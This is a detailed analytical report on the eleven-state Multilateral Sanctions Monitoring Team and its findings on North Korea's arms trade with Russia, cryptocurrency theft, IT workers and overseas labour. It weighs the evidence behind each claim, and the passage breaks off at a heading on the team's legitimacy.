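In the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Letter dated 29 May 2025* (2025), the ambassadors wrote that the team "does not replace the Panel", although the attached report says that the eleven states formed the team to continue the panel's work. By September 2026 the states were still urging the Council to re-establish the panel "in the same strength and structure", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*.

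The letter could not give the report the standing of a panel report. The 1718 Committee had a formal duty to examine the panel's reports, but the ambassadors could only "encourage" it to consider this one. The committee can act on information about alleged violations, but only with the consent of Russia, whose conduct was the report's main subject.

### Who can stop a finding

| | Panel of Experts | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team |
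|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Security Council resolution 1874 (2009), with a mandate renewed about once a year | Joint statement of eleven governments (2024), with no end date |
| Members | Eight experts (seven until 2013) appointed by the UN Secretary-General, including one from Russia and one from China | Officials from eleven governments, without Russia or China |
| Who drafts | The experts | The participating states; who leads the drafting is not public |
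| Who can block a finding | Any one of the experts | No outside state; the rule among the eleven is not public |
| Publication rhythm | Usually two reports a year | No fixed schedule; reports in May 2025, October 2025 and September 2026 |
| Themes covered | The sanctions as a whole | One main theme per report: military cooperation with Russia, cyber theft and IT workers, overseas labour |

The panel's former coordinator thought its consensus rule did great damage. The experts could publish only what they all agreed on, so the Russian and Chinese experts could keep out whole investigations and weaken the analysis in others. The UN Secretariat employed the experts under contracts that required impartiality, but in his view it did nothing to enforce them. Governments became less willing to share intelligence because they saw that the panel would not be allowed to use it. In April 2024, six months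 before the eleven states founded the team, he concluded that a monitor outside the UN could do better work.

The team has solved the problem he described, but it differs from his proposal in other ways. He wanted trained investigators of any nationality, whose contracts would require them to be objective and who would agree to stay out of cases involving their own countries. He also suggested housing them in an international organisation and giving them lawyers, because companies named by a body outside the UN might sue. The team instead has officials who answer to their governments. His panel used intelligence as a starting point and corroborated it before publication, whereas in the team the governments that supply the intelligence also decide whether it is good enough to publish.

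In a more favourable view quoted in 38 North's article on the team, the Russian and Chinese experts "provided a challenge function" that made the panel's eventual consensus more powerful. Prenotification restores a little of that challenge, because governments can now contest a claim before the team publishes it. But they see the claim late and have no say over the final text.

The eleven states may also restrain one another. 38 North expected some political bargaining, because many of them trade heavily with China and because Washington might treat Russian entities leniently during ceasefire talks over Ukraine. The published reports show no obvious sign of this. The second names China as the base of most of the IT workers and links at least fifteen Chinese banks to money laundering. The United States also put its name to all three reports under President Trump, whose commitment 38 North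 had doubted. But outsiders would not see any findings the governments agreed to leave out, and the team has no equivalent of the panel's dissenting experts, who might have disclosed them.

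## What has the team reported on North Korea's arms trade with Russia?

The team's first report covers military cooperation between North Korea and Russia from January 2024 to April 2025, and some earlier events. The team's eleven member states conclude that North Korea sent ammunition, missiles, guns and soldiers for Russia's war in Ukraine, and that Russia supplied North Korea with air defence equipment, oil and banking services. North Korea accused the team of fabricating the report, according to TRT World's *N Korea slams monitoring group's report on its military cooperation with Russia*, so it matters how much of the evidence outsiders can check.

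The table lists the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's main claims and the resolutions that the alleged acts would breach. "Strong" means that outsiders can check the evidence or that the accused governments have admitted the act. "Moderate" means that some evidence from other sources supports the claim, and "weak" means that the claim relies on governments' statements.

| Claim | Basis given in the report | Resolutions breached | Strength of the evidence |
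|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 million rounds of ammunition in 49 shipments, January to mid-December 2024 | One participating state | 1718, 1874, 2270 | Strong for the shipments, weak for the total |
| Over 20,000 containers of munitions and related goods since September 2023 | One participating state | 1718, 1874, 2270 | Moderate |
| At least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024 | One participating state; missile debris | 1718, 1874, 2270 | Strong for the origin, weak for the number |
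| Over 200 heavy guns, rocket launchers and other vehicles | One participating state; a photograph | 1718, 1874, 2270 | Moderate |
| Over 11,000 troops, whom Russia trained | One participating state; both governments' statements | 1718, 1874, 2270 (the training) | Strong for the deployment, moderate for the rest |
| Russian air defence and jamming equipment for North Korea | One participating state; a press report | 1718, 1874, 2270 | Weak |
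| Over a million barrels of oil, March to October 2024 | Outside researchers | 2397 | Strong for the breach of the cap, moderate for the amount |
| Accounts for two North Korean banks in South Ossetia | One participating state; a US sanctions notice | 2270 | Weak, though detailed |

### The missile from Kharkiv

A ballistic missile struck Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city, on 2 January 2024, and a team from Conflict Armament Research examined the wreckage eight days later. The organisation's *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024) compares the wreckage with official North Korean photographs and with a Russian missile, the Iskander. The tail was 110 centimetres across, against about 95 for the Iskander. The jet vane actuators, which steer the missile by redirecting its thrust, also differed from the Russian ones in size, shape and construction. At the front of the motor,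 20 bolts were evenly spaced around a central disc, exactly as in a photograph from the North Korean plant that reportedly assembles these missiles. The label of a barometer also had a handwritten Korean letter on it.

Several parts bore the number 112. The investigators could not tell at first whether this referred to the factory, called the February 11 plant, or to 2023, which is year 112 in North Korea's Juche calendar. Evidence from a missile that came down in Rozhivka, in the Kyiv region, on 18 August 2024 made the calendar year the much more likely explanation. Two of its actuators bore the number 113, and a factory code was unlikely to increase by one with the new year. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024) therefore dates that missile to 2024. If this is correct, North Korea built it and Russia fired it within eight months.

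Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) describes more than 290 foreign-made components in the Kharkiv missile, three quarters of them linked to American companies. From the date codes on some of the components, the investigators concluded that the missile could not have been assembled before March 2023. Its sale to Russia must therefore have breached the embargo, which began in 2006. North Korea's production of the missile was a separate breach of resolution 1718.

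The investigators are not entirely independent of the team's members. Germany's foreign ministry and the EU helped pay for the two later studies, and Ukraine had an obvious interest in the findings. But the investigators published measurements and photographs, though they withheld some markings, and others have reached the same conclusion about the missile. The three UN panel experts who visited Ukraine did so, and in its report *North Korea*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency matched the debris to pictures in North Korean state media.

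The team writes that Conflict Armament Research identified every missile it examined as a Hwasong-11A or Hwasong-11B. This overstates the group's certainty about the four from August, which it called "probably" one of these or a variant, but the sanctions breach is the same in either case.

The number of missiles is much less certain. The team's figure of at least 100 in 2024 comes from one state, while Conflict Armament Research had documented five. Ukraine's prosecutor general had accused Russia of firing at least 24 by early 2024, according to CSIS, a research institute in Washington. A hundred for the full year is therefore plausible, but no public evidence confirms it.

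The same state reported that North Korea had sent Russia parts of three brigades' worth of heavy artillery, including 170mm self-propelled guns and 240mm rocket launchers. The team published a photograph of one such gun on its way through Russia. Ukraine's intelligence chief gave a similar total, 120 guns and 120 launchers, and Ukrainian drones filmed some of them in Russia's Kursk region.

### How many shells?

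The evidence for the number of shells is weaker. One unnamed state told the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that Russian ships had delivered "as many as 9 million rounds" of artillery and rocket ammunition in 49 shipments between January and mid-December 2024. The same state apparently counted the 20,000 containers. The team does not explain how the state arrived at either figure.

The ships almost certainly carried ammunition. The UN panel could not see inside the containers, but journalists have since traced North Korean shells to Russian artillery units. Reuters' *Thousands of troops, millions of shells* (2025) describes nine reports by these units, which Ukraine intercepted. North Korean munitions were prevalent in six of them, and one unit used nothing else on one day. The reporters also saw Russian firing tables, which gunners use to aim a particular shell, including a 60-page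 document on using North Korean shells in a Russian gun.

The total number of rounds is harder to establish. As well as the figure of 9 million, the team gives the Open Source Centre's estimate of 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025, which is much lower even though it covers about eight more months.

The centre's analysts had satellite images of ships unloading in Russia for 41 voyages. For another 23, they had only images of the North Korean port of Rajin, so they compared the containers that went aboard with those left on the pier. They built 3D models of the ships to check how many containers each could hold, and estimated a total of about 15,800 containers. To convert containers into rounds, they used shares from Ukrainian sources, assuming that 60 per cent of the crates held 122mm howitzer shells, 25 per cent held 152mm shells and 15 per cent held 122mm rockets.

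In March 2026 the Russian investigative outlet IStories and the Open Source Centre published a fuller count. IStories' *Inside the Pipeline* (2026) uses movement records for the four ships, which revealed 32 more deliveries. The new container total is partly an estimate, because the analysts assumed that each of those 32 voyages carried the average load of the others.

| Estimate | Period | Voyages | Rounds | Rounds per voyage |
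|---|---|---|---|---|
| One participating state | January to mid-December 2024 | 49 | Up to 9 million | Up to 184,000 |
| Open Source Centre, April 2025 | August 2023 to March 2025 | 64 | 4.2 to 5.8 million | 66,000 to 91,000 |
| IStories and Open Source Centre, March 2026 | September 2023 to January 2026 | At least 112 | 8 to 11 million | 71,000 to 98,000 |

Missed voyages explain part of the gap. The list that Reuters published has 35 shipments for the months in which the state counted 49, and the centre conceded that bad weather often hid the ports from satellites. But even 49 shipments would have carried only 3.2 to 4.4 million rounds at the centre's average load.

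The rest of the gap must come from the state's estimate of what each ship carried. Its figure is for "mixed" ammunition and may include 82mm mortar rounds, which the centre left out. A container holds more of these than of howitzer shells because they are much smaller. But to close the gap, mortar rounds and other calibres would have to make up more than half of the 9 million, and nobody has published evidence that they did.

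The state may also have assumed fuller containers. The centre's estimates imply some 270 to 370 rounds per container. At that rate, the 9 million rounds for 2024 alone would fill at least 24,000 containers, but the state counted "over 20,000" for a period that began in September 2023. Its two figures are consistent only if the containers held smaller rounds, or more of them, than the centre believed.

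The two estimates also differ in that "as many as" 9 million is a maximum, while the centre called its range conservative. Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine* misreported the maximum as a minimum, "at least 9 million".

An estimate of about 4 million large rounds in 2024 is easier to defend than 9 million. IStories puts average deliveries at 350,000 a month, or 4.2 million a year. Ukraine's military intelligence, which had no reason to play the trade down, told Reuters in spring 2025 that North Korea had sent 4 million shells since mid-2023, not counting mortar rounds. These estimates are not fully independent, since the centre took its assumptions about the crates from Ukrainian sources. Still, no other published figure for a single year is close to 9 million, and nobody can examine the method behind that one.

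Even the lower estimates are very large compared with Russia's own production, which Ukrainian and Western officials put at 2 to 2.3 million shells in 2024. RUSI's *Brothers in Arms*, which assesses the centre's estimate, suggests that North Korea may have supplied 40 per cent of Russia's ammunition.

The container count has better support. The White House had cited more than 10,000 containers by late February 2024, and in April 2025 the top US general in Europe told Congress that another 13,000 had followed within the past year. Together these figures fit "over 20,000". But the United States belongs to the team and may be the unnamed state, in which case all the figures come from the same source. The satellite count of 15,800 is stronger evidence. It is lower, but the analysts knew they had missed some voyages, which could explain the gap.

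### Troops, and what Russia sent back

One participating state told the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that over 11,000 North Korean soldiers arrived in eastern Russia in late 2024 and then moved to Kursk, where Ukraine had seized territory that August. The same state estimated that at least 3,000 more followed by March 2025. The team published satellite images from 16 October 2024 that show about 640 suspected North Korean soldiers in total at two Russian bases, far too few to confirm the state's figures.

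Russia and North Korea themselves provided better confirmation of the troop deployment. In mid-April 2025, Reuters reported that neither government had publicly acknowledged the troops. Both did so before the end of the month, and North Korea said that Kim Jong Un himself had decided to send them under the partnership treaty he signed with Russia in June 2024. These acknowledgments did not confirm the number of troops or amount to an admission that either government had broken sanctions.

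The team bases its legal case on the ban on military training and does not argue that sending soldiers abroad is in itself a breach. Russia and North Korea did not admit to any training, but one state says that Russian forces taught the North Koreans artillery, drone and infantry skills, including how to clear trenches. Two captured soldiers told Ukrainian interrogators that they had exercised at training grounds after they arrived, according to an intelligence document that Reuters reviewed. Prisoners' statements to their captors are poor evidence on their own, but it would be surprising if Russia had put thousands of foreign infantrymen into its lines without any instruction. The treaty between the two countries is not a defence, since under the UN Charter a state's duties to the UN override its other agreements.

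The evidence for Russian arms going to North Korea is the weakest in the report. One state says Russia delivered at least one Pantsir, a vehicle that shoots down aircraft and drones. For other short-range air defences, the team cites a press report of remarks by South Korea's national security adviser, whose government is a participating state. The report includes no photographs of any of this equipment. The claim is plausible, because North Korea presumably wanted something in return for its shells, but outsiders cannot check it.

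One state also says that Russia sent back data on how the North Korean missiles performed, and that this improved their guidance. Ukrainian officials noticed that the missiles became more accurate, but this does not prove that Russia sent data, because the manufacturer might have corrected some faults without Russian help. The US general who spoke about the containers was almost certain that Russia was passing on missile technology, but Reuters could not verify his claim.

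### Ships, aircraft and bank accounts

The team names four Russian cargo ships, the *Angara*, *Maria*, *Lady R* and *Maia-1*, and includes a dated picture of each at Rajin. The dates are all within a day of those in Reuters' voyage list. The Open Source Centre supplied that list and the picture of the *Maia-1*, but the other three pictures came from a participating state, so governments and private researchers seem to have tracked the same ships separately.

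IStories later added evidence from the ships' own documents, which listed the South Korean port of Busan as the destination on more than 100 voyages. South Korean port registers show no visit by any of the four ships. Crew members were supposed to hand in their phones, but they posted more than 60 photographs and videos from the trips. One sailor tagged his video "Busan", but a navigation screen visible in it showed the ship near Rajin.

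The ships were already known before the team reported on them. Lloyd's List's *Commercial shipping ‘used for North Korea-Russia munitions shipments’* recounts that the British think tank RUSI tracked the *Angara* and *Maria* in 2023. The UN panel took up the case after that. South Korea had also sanctioned the *Angara* and *Lady R*, according to WorldECR's *Seoul sanctions Russian ships and firms for arms and money transfers*.

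The team also lists six Russian aircraft that it says carried ballistic missiles or related cargo in November and December 2023. It gives the tail number of each aircraft and the transponder codes of four, so that others can look for the flights. Its one picture is of an Il-76 transport at Pyongyang's airport on 27 December, six days before the strike on Kharkiv. The timing fits the team's account well, but the picture does not show what was on board.

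The team says that two North Korean banks on the UN sanctions list have used rouble accounts at MRB Bank in South Ossetia, a Georgian region under Russian occupation, since November 2023. Resolution 2270 forbids such relationships with North Korean banks unless the 1718 Committee approves them. The report gives less detail about the accounts than its source, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Key Actors in Sanctions Evasion Scheme* (2024), which exposed the network eight months earlier. In the American account, as summarised by the Georgian news site Civil.ge, Russia's central bank organised the scheme, couriers delivered millions of dollars and roubles in banknotes, and some of the money paid for Russian fuel. The allegation is specific, but neither the Treasury's announcement nor the report includes bank records that an outsider could examine.

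The team's list of people and companies that brokered arms deals likewise cites a US Treasury announcement. A smaller finding, which does not depend on intelligence, is that Kim Jong Sik, a North Korean munitions official under a UN travel ban, attended a military fair in Moscow in August 2024. Resolution 1718 required Russia to keep him out.

### The oil calculation

In April 2025 the 1718 Committee's website showed that two states had reported delivering about 300,000 barrels of refined oil to North Korea in 2024, or 60 per cent of the yearly cap of 500,000. But the Open Source Centre and the BBC had counted 43 visits by North Korean tankers to an oil terminal in Russia's Far East between March and October 2024, and estimated that the tankers took away more than a million barrels.

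That is about 23,000 barrels per visit. If the researchers had overestimated the loads by a factor of two, shipments from this one terminal would still have reached the cap in eight months, before counting any other imports that year. Even if the 300,000 reported barrels were all part of the same million, about 700,000 went unreported.

The total is uncertain because it is based on the number of ships rather than on measurements of what they loaded. The cap also covers only refined products, so any crude oil on board would not count towards it. Even so, only a large error would bring North Korea back under the limit. The BBC had already published the finding in November 2024, and the UN panel had reported breaches of the cap every year since 2018.

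### What has come out since

Lloyd's List similarly noted that the panel had already identified much of what the report said about shipping. It considered the new part to be evidence that shipments had grown in volume and speed since the veto. Aaron Arnold, a former panel member, told it that the flow of arms and soldiers had increased significantly. That is true of soldiers, who only began to arrive in October 2024. But Reuters' list of voyages, though incomplete, suggests that ammunition shipments slowed, with 34 trips in the seven months to March 2024 and 30 in the following twelve.

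Deliveries seem to have fallen further since. Ukraine's military intelligence said in November 2025 that they had dropped by more than half because North Korea was running out of stock, and that half the shells had to be refurbished in Russia before use. IStories found that only two of the four ships were still on the route. The *Angara* last sailed to North Korea in January 2026, and the *Lady R* probably left for another load in March. The smaller fleet is consistent with the Ukrainian claim, though Russia may also have needed fewer shells.

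The cooperation has moved towards drones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How North Korea Has Bolstered Russia's War in Ukraine* reports that North Korean troops who began with infantry assaults over open ground have since learned to fight with drones. By September 2026, the participating states were also reporting, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, that North Korean labourers make military drones in Russian factories.

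According to IStories, a Spanish investigation concluded that the *Ursa Major*, a Russian cargo ship that sank off Spain in late 2024, was carrying reactor parts for a North Korean submarine. This is the most serious allegation about what Russia has given in return for arms, because helping with nuclear propulsion would be a far bigger step than supplying a Pantsir. But IStories mentions the cargo only in passing and offers no evidence of its own, and the team's May 2025 report does not mention the ship.

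## What has it reported on cyber theft and overseas workers?

North Korea also earns foreign currency by stealing cryptocurrency and sending its citizens to work abroad. The team covered theft and IT workers in its second report, of 22 October 2025, and overseas labour in general in its third, of 16 September 2026. Its evidence on the thefts is good, but its estimates of how many North Koreans work abroad and how much they bring in are so wide that they support only a few conclusions.

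### Forty thefts

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, about 50 per cent more than the year before, and at least $1.65 billion from January to September 2025. Most of the 2025 total came from a single theft in February from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The team puts Bybit's loss at $1.4 billion in its summary and at $1.46 billion in its list of thefts.

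Outsiders can check these totals more easily than the ammunition figures in the first report. The team lists the date, victim and amount of each of 40 thefts, and the amounts add up exactly to its totals. Public ledgers called blockchains also record cryptocurrency transfers, so anyone with suitable software can confirm that money left a victim's wallet and try to follow it. The ledgers do not identify the thief, but the FBI had already blamed North Korea for the two largest thefts, from Bybit and the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, which lost $308 million in May 2024.

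Some of the details are less reliable. The team writes that the hacking group CryptoCore stole at least $33.5 million up to May 2025, but the thefts its own list attributes to CryptoCore total $82 million. The list attributes a $55 million theft from the exchange BTCTurk to another group, TraderTraitor, but a later passage, based on one company's information, counts it among thefts by IT workers. These inconsistencies don't change the totals, but they make a single "high confidence" rating for the whole report hard to justify.

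The totals also measure what the victims lost, which is more than North Korea gained. The hackers pay fees and brokers' commissions, prices move while they hold the coins, and police sometimes seize part of the money. The team calculates that the thefts made up about a third of North Korea's foreign currency income in 2024, but it counted the coins at their full value when stolen, so the real share was probably smaller.

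### From a job offer to cash

Bybit had kept the stolen money in a "cold wallet", which stays offline except when its owner moves funds. Several authorised people had to approve each transfer, using software from another company, Safe{Wallet}. The hackers, from the TraderTraitor group, attacked that company instead of Bybit.

In early February 2025, North Korean hackers emailed one of Safe{Wallet}'s developers. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, they probably posed as recruiters and sent malicious code disguised as a pre-employment test. Running the code gave them access to the developer's computer, and from there to Safe{Wallet}'s Amazon cloud account. They could then alter the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. On 21 February, the staff approved what looked like a routine internal transfer but in fact gave the hackers control of Bybit's cold wallet.

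Security firms have published technical analyses of the altered page. The account of the job offer comes from only one participating state, though it closely resembles the DMM Bitcoin theft, in which a hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn sent a fake test to an employee of a wallet company.

The team does not follow all of Bybit's money, but it describes the usual route:

1. The hackers swap the stolen tokens for a major cryptocurrency, usually ether, on exchanges that do not check identities.
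2. Sometimes they use a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to hide where each came from.
3. They convert the ether to bitcoin through "bridges", which connect different blockchains, and store it in wallets that no company controls.
4. When they want cash, they convert the bitcoin in two further steps into Tether, a token worth one US dollar.
5. They send the Tether to a private broker, usually in China, who keeps a commission and pays out ordinary money, often into bank accounts that the hackers control through Chinese bank cards.

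Tether's issuer can freeze its tokens, which is probably why the hackers store their money in bitcoin and buy Tether only shortly before they sell it.

The team reports that a broker in Hong Kong had cashed out over $100 million of the Bybit money by April 2025, and that a broker in Russia handled at least $60 million, some of it from Bybit. Together, these sums equal about a ninth of the amount stolen from Bybit. The team states in one passage that North Korea had cashed out all the money by September 2025, and in another that it had "likely" done so. The more cautious wording fits the published evidence better.

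Stolen cryptocurrency is of little use without this sort of preparation. In March 2024 a North Korean developer working on the online game Munchables stole $62.5 million from it. The fast bridges out of the game's blockchain accepted no more than 3 ether at a time, and the official one imposed a 14-day wait. The thief cashed out only about $6,000 and returned the rest the next day.

### IT workers and Chinese banks

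North Korean IT workers take remote jobs under false identities and send most of their pay home. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found groups of them in at least eight countries: China, Russia, Laos, Cambodia, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Nigeria and Tanzania. It estimates that 1,000 to 1,500 are in China, far more than in any other country. Others work from North Korea itself. The workers sometimes use ChatGPT to help invent their identities, and they collect their pay through helpers in other countries, including the United States and Japan.

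The team says in its summary that North Korea used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from IT work or theft. In the chapter on laundering, it names eighteen, including the four big state banks. For some accounts, the team gives card numbers and holders' names so that the banks can investigate. But the list of banks includes no sums or dates, so it is not clear how much money passed through each one. Many of the accounts are in the names of Chinese citizens, and a bank may not have known who was using them.

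38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* calls the team's report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber operations. It praises the diagrams showing which ministry runs which front company, and the estimate that each IT worker earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month, which is more concrete than the ranges in earlier government warnings. It also credits the team with documenting that some IT workers took part in thefts.

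Its main criticism is that the team treats IT workers as a branch of the hacking programme, although most of them may simply be there to earn wages. The team's own list supports this. It attributes ten of the 40 thefts to IT workers, but those ten account for only $23 million, less than one per cent of the total, while TraderTraitor alone took $2.58 billion. An employer who has unknowingly hired a North Korean should still worry about theft, but the typical IT worker seems much more valuable to Pyongyang for wages than for theft.

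38 North also objects that the team describes many ways of moving IT workers' pay without explaining how they connect or which intermediaries matter most. A government with few investigators would have to work this out for itself. The criticism is fair for wages but less so for stolen cryptocurrency, because there the team sets out the usual sequence of steps.

### Why theft counts as a sanctions breach

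The team's legal argument about cyber theft relies mainly on the asset freeze, because none of the resolutions it cites was written with cryptocurrency theft in mind. Resolutions 1718, 2094 and 2270 require every state to freeze the funds and "economic resources" of people and bodies on the UN sanctions list, and of anyone acting for them or under their control. The Council listed the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, in 2016. The team says TraderTraitor belongs to this agency. If so, a listed body controls the coins TraderTraitor steals, and any state where they turn up must freeze them.

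The argument therefore concerns what governments do after a theft. Robbing an exchange is a crime under national law whoever does it, but a government breaches sanctions if it fails to freeze the stolen money as it passes through an exchange, broker or bank in its jurisdiction. Resolution 2094 also requires governments to prevent financial transfers that could contribute to North Korea's weapons programmes.

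The other cases in the report are simpler. The labour ban in resolutions 2375 and 2397 covers IT workers abroad just as it covers builders and waitresses, and the deadline for sending them home was December 2019. The arms embargo applies whether North Korea sells weapons for cryptocurrency or cash. The team cites a late-2024 contract to sell portable anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in Tether.

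This interpretation of the asset freeze is not new. The UN panel also reported on North Korea's hacking units and their money laundering, even though its Russian and Chinese experts could block findings. 38 North criticises the report on other grounds but does not question the legal argument.

A government could still contest it in two ways. It could dispute that the thieves work for a listed body. The evidence for this often comes from participating states' intelligence, and the team describes the affiliation of two groups, Moonstone Sleet and Contagious Interview, as unconfirmed. A government could also point out that some units belong to bodies the team does not count as listed, such as the Ministry of State Security. For North Korean state bodies that are not on the list, resolution 2270 requires a freeze only if the state concerned determines that they are associated with banned activities,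 so a reluctant government can avoid the duty by never making that determination. Neither objection would help much in the Bybit case, because the FBI has also attributed that theft to TraderTraitor, and the agency that runs the group is on the list.

### Students on building sites

The third report covers North Korean labor abroad, which the resolutions explicitly forbid. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans work in at least 17 countries and earned their government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. It estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 of them are in China and 15,000 to 30,000 are in Russia.

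Russia hides the workers by admitting them as students. The Russian investigative outlet The Insider has described how one Moscow college, the Sodeystvie Arts and Humanities College, takes part. Clients must order at least 100 workers at a time, and the college receives 3,500 roubles (about $45) a month for each, plus 8.7 per cent of their wages. Its revenue rose fivefold in 2024. The team's report also discusses the college. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia using North Korean laborers on student visas to illicitly build drones*, the team adds that Russia changed its law to let foreigners on student visas earn money, and that the scheme involved bribing universities. Voice of America's *25 тис. північнокорейців працюють на дроновому виробництві в Росії*, a Ukrainian-language article on the report, says that a private recruitment firm, the Interstate Migration Center, arranges most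 of the placements.

Visa statistics support the finding. The Insider reports that Russia issued 35,849 student visas to North Koreans in 2025, up from 8,616 in 2024. It is unlikely that so many went there to study. According to The Moscow Times' *North Korean Workers in Russia Face Slave-Like Conditions* (2025), which cites the BBC, nearly 8,000 of the 13,000 North Koreans who travelled to Russia in 2024 had student visas.

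But visas are a poor guide to how many workers are in the country. Russia issued more student visas in 2025 than the team's highest estimate of North Korean workers there at the end of that year. Some visa holders may never have travelled, and others may have gone home. The Insider also found that official figures recorded only 295 border crossings by North Koreans in the first quarter of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the number of visas. Forecasts have also been a poor guide. The team's second report said North Korea planned to send 40,000 more workers to Russia, and The Moscow Times mentioned a possible total of 50,000 by the end of 2025. The team later estimated that no more than 30,000 were there.

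Resolution 2397 covers North Koreans who earn income in a country, even if they hold student visas. Cedric Ryngaert, a professor of international law at Utrecht, told The Insider that Russia was probably violating resolutions 2375 and 2397 if the outlet's findings were correct. The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* later described the visas as a way to circumvent sanctions without "a formal breach", which is too generous to Russia.

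Global Rights Compliance's *New Report Reveals Testimonies of North Koreans Exploited Across Russia* (2026) summarises interviews with 21 North Korean men and women working on building sites in three Russian cities. They described shifts of up to 16 hours, confiscated passports and having to pay the state $600 to $700 a month, or as much as $850 for some. Workers who fall short owe the difference the next month, so some finish a year in debt. This agrees with the team's statement that the government takes 80 to 90 per cent of wages and sometimes more than a worker has earned. But the interviews cover only 21 construction workers in Russia, so their accounts can't be generalised to North Koreans in Chinese factories, who are probably more numerous.

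### How many build drones?

The team claims that North Koreans assemble attack drones at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan, for Russia to use against Ukraine. The plant there makes the Geran, a Russian version of the Iranian Shahed drone. *С фалшиви студентски визи*, a Bulgarian news article, quotes the report's figure of "up to 25,000" North Koreans working there.

That number does not fit well with the rest of the report. If 25,000 people worked at Alabuga, the total number of North Korean workers in Russia could not have been as low as 15,000, and even a total of 30,000 would leave only 5,000 for everything else. Yet the same article reports that the workers in Russia are mainly in construction and farming. The plant may have hired more people since the national estimate, which dates from the end of 2025, or the figure could be a target or the site's capacity.

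A month later, Victor Cha and Joseph Kim gave a lower estimate in a study for CSIS and the George W. Bush Institute, writing that up to 12,000 North Koreans could have been sent to Alabuga, according to UA.News' *North Korean workers in Alabuga may boost Pyongyang drone program*. Their source was Ukrainian military intelligence, which has an interest in publicising the matter but no obvious reason to understate it. Even 12,000 would be a large share of the North Koreans in Russia.

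Headlines have used the maximum figure, as they did with the 9 million rounds of ammunition. One example is Censor.NET's *Russia has engaged up to 25,000 workers from North Korea*. The Kyiv Independent wrote that most of the workers in Russia were making drones, but the team's summary says only that some labourers do so, without giving a share.

Employing any number of North Koreans at the plant breaches the labour ban, and may also breach two other restrictions. Voice of America notes that the team cites resolution 2270, which forbids specialised training that could help North Korea build delivery systems for nuclear weapons, and resolution 2321, which restricts scientific and technical cooperation. Cha and Kim fear that a few hundred technicians who had learned to mass-produce the Geran could greatly help Pyongyang's own drone programme.

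### Testing the labour figures

China and Russia account for nearly all the workers in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's estimate. Their combined figures are 35,000 to 100,000, which leaves 600 to 1,280 people, or between one and two per cent of the total, for at least fifteen other countries. The total of 101,280 looks far more precise than it is, because the team seems to have added careful counts of small groups to an estimate for China whose upper end is 50,000 above its lower end.

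The earnings figures are harder to reproduce. The team estimates that a worker in Russia earns an average of $7,500 a year and that monthly wages there may be up to five times those in China, depending on the industry. The earnings in the table come from applying these two figures to its headcounts.

| Workers | Number | Assumed yearly wage | Total wages in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 15,000–30,000 | $7,500 | $113–225 million |
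| China, at the Russian wage | 20,000–70,000 | $7,500 | $150–525 million |
| China, at a fifth of it | 20,000–70,000 | $1,500 | $30–105 million |
| All other countries | 600–1,280 | $7,500 | $5–10 million |
| All countries, China at the Russian wage | 35,600–101,280 | $7,500 | $267–760 million |
| All countries, China at a fifth of it | 35,600–101,280 | $1,500 in China, $7,500 elsewhere | $147–340 million |

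The workers in Russia thus earn only about a quarter of the $450 million to $800 million in revenue that the team reports. Those in China would have to earn most of the rest, although the team believes that many of them are paid much less. Even if everybody earned the Russian wage, it would take 60,000 workers to reach $450 million, so at these wages the low estimates of worker numbers and revenue can't both be right.

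The wage estimate for Russia may be too low. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea's Forced Labor Reaching EU Supply Chains* (2026) gives about $800 a month, or $9,600 a year, based on the interviews by Global Rights Compliance. That would raise the Russian total to between $144 million and $288 million, which still leaves a large gap.

IT workers could account for part of the gap. At $3,500 to $10,000 a month, the 1,000 to 1,500 in China would earn between $42 million and $180 million a year. Adding this to the lower of the two totals in the table gives roughly $190 million to $520 million, which overlaps with the team's range of $450 million to $800 million only if the headcounts and wages are all near their maximum. The team may also have counted business profits, such as those of restaurants, or used a higher average wage for China. Its range can't be checked without its method, so it is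 better treated as an unverified claim.

Other published figures do little to narrow the team's ranges. Global Rights Compliance refers to over 100,000 workers in 40 countries who earn $500 million a year for the state. Voice of America attributes a figure of more than 100,000 to the UN in 2024, the year of the panel's last report. The two headcounts probably have the same origin, so they should count as one estimate. That estimate is close to the team's maximum but covers more than twice as many countries. $500 million from 100,000 workers would be about $5,000 each. Dividing the team's highest revenue by its highest headcount gives about $7,900 per worker, and dividing its lowest revenue by its lowest headcount gives $12,600.

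The ranges are wide, but they indicate that at least tens of thousands of North Koreans were still working abroad six years after the deadline for sending them home. Nearly all were in China and Russia, permanent members of the Security Council that had voted for the ban. Even on cautious assumptions, their wages came to at least about $100 million a year, though the total was probably much less than the hackers stole.

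The team's ranges are too wide to show whether the number of workers is rising or falling. It reports that 10,000 to 20,000 workers left China between 2023 and 2025 and that about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. An estimate of 20,000 to 70,000 is too imprecise to reflect either change. The ranges are also too wide for a useful comparison with the UN's figure of 100,000. Based on what the team has published, the number could have halved since 2024 or not fallen at all, so governments can't use its totals to judge whether enforcement is working.

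The small numbers may be more useful. If 600 to 1,280 people are spread over fifteen countries, the average is around 40 to 85 per country, and a labour inspectorate can look for a group of that size at a named clinic or building site.

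## Is the team legitimate without a Council mandate?

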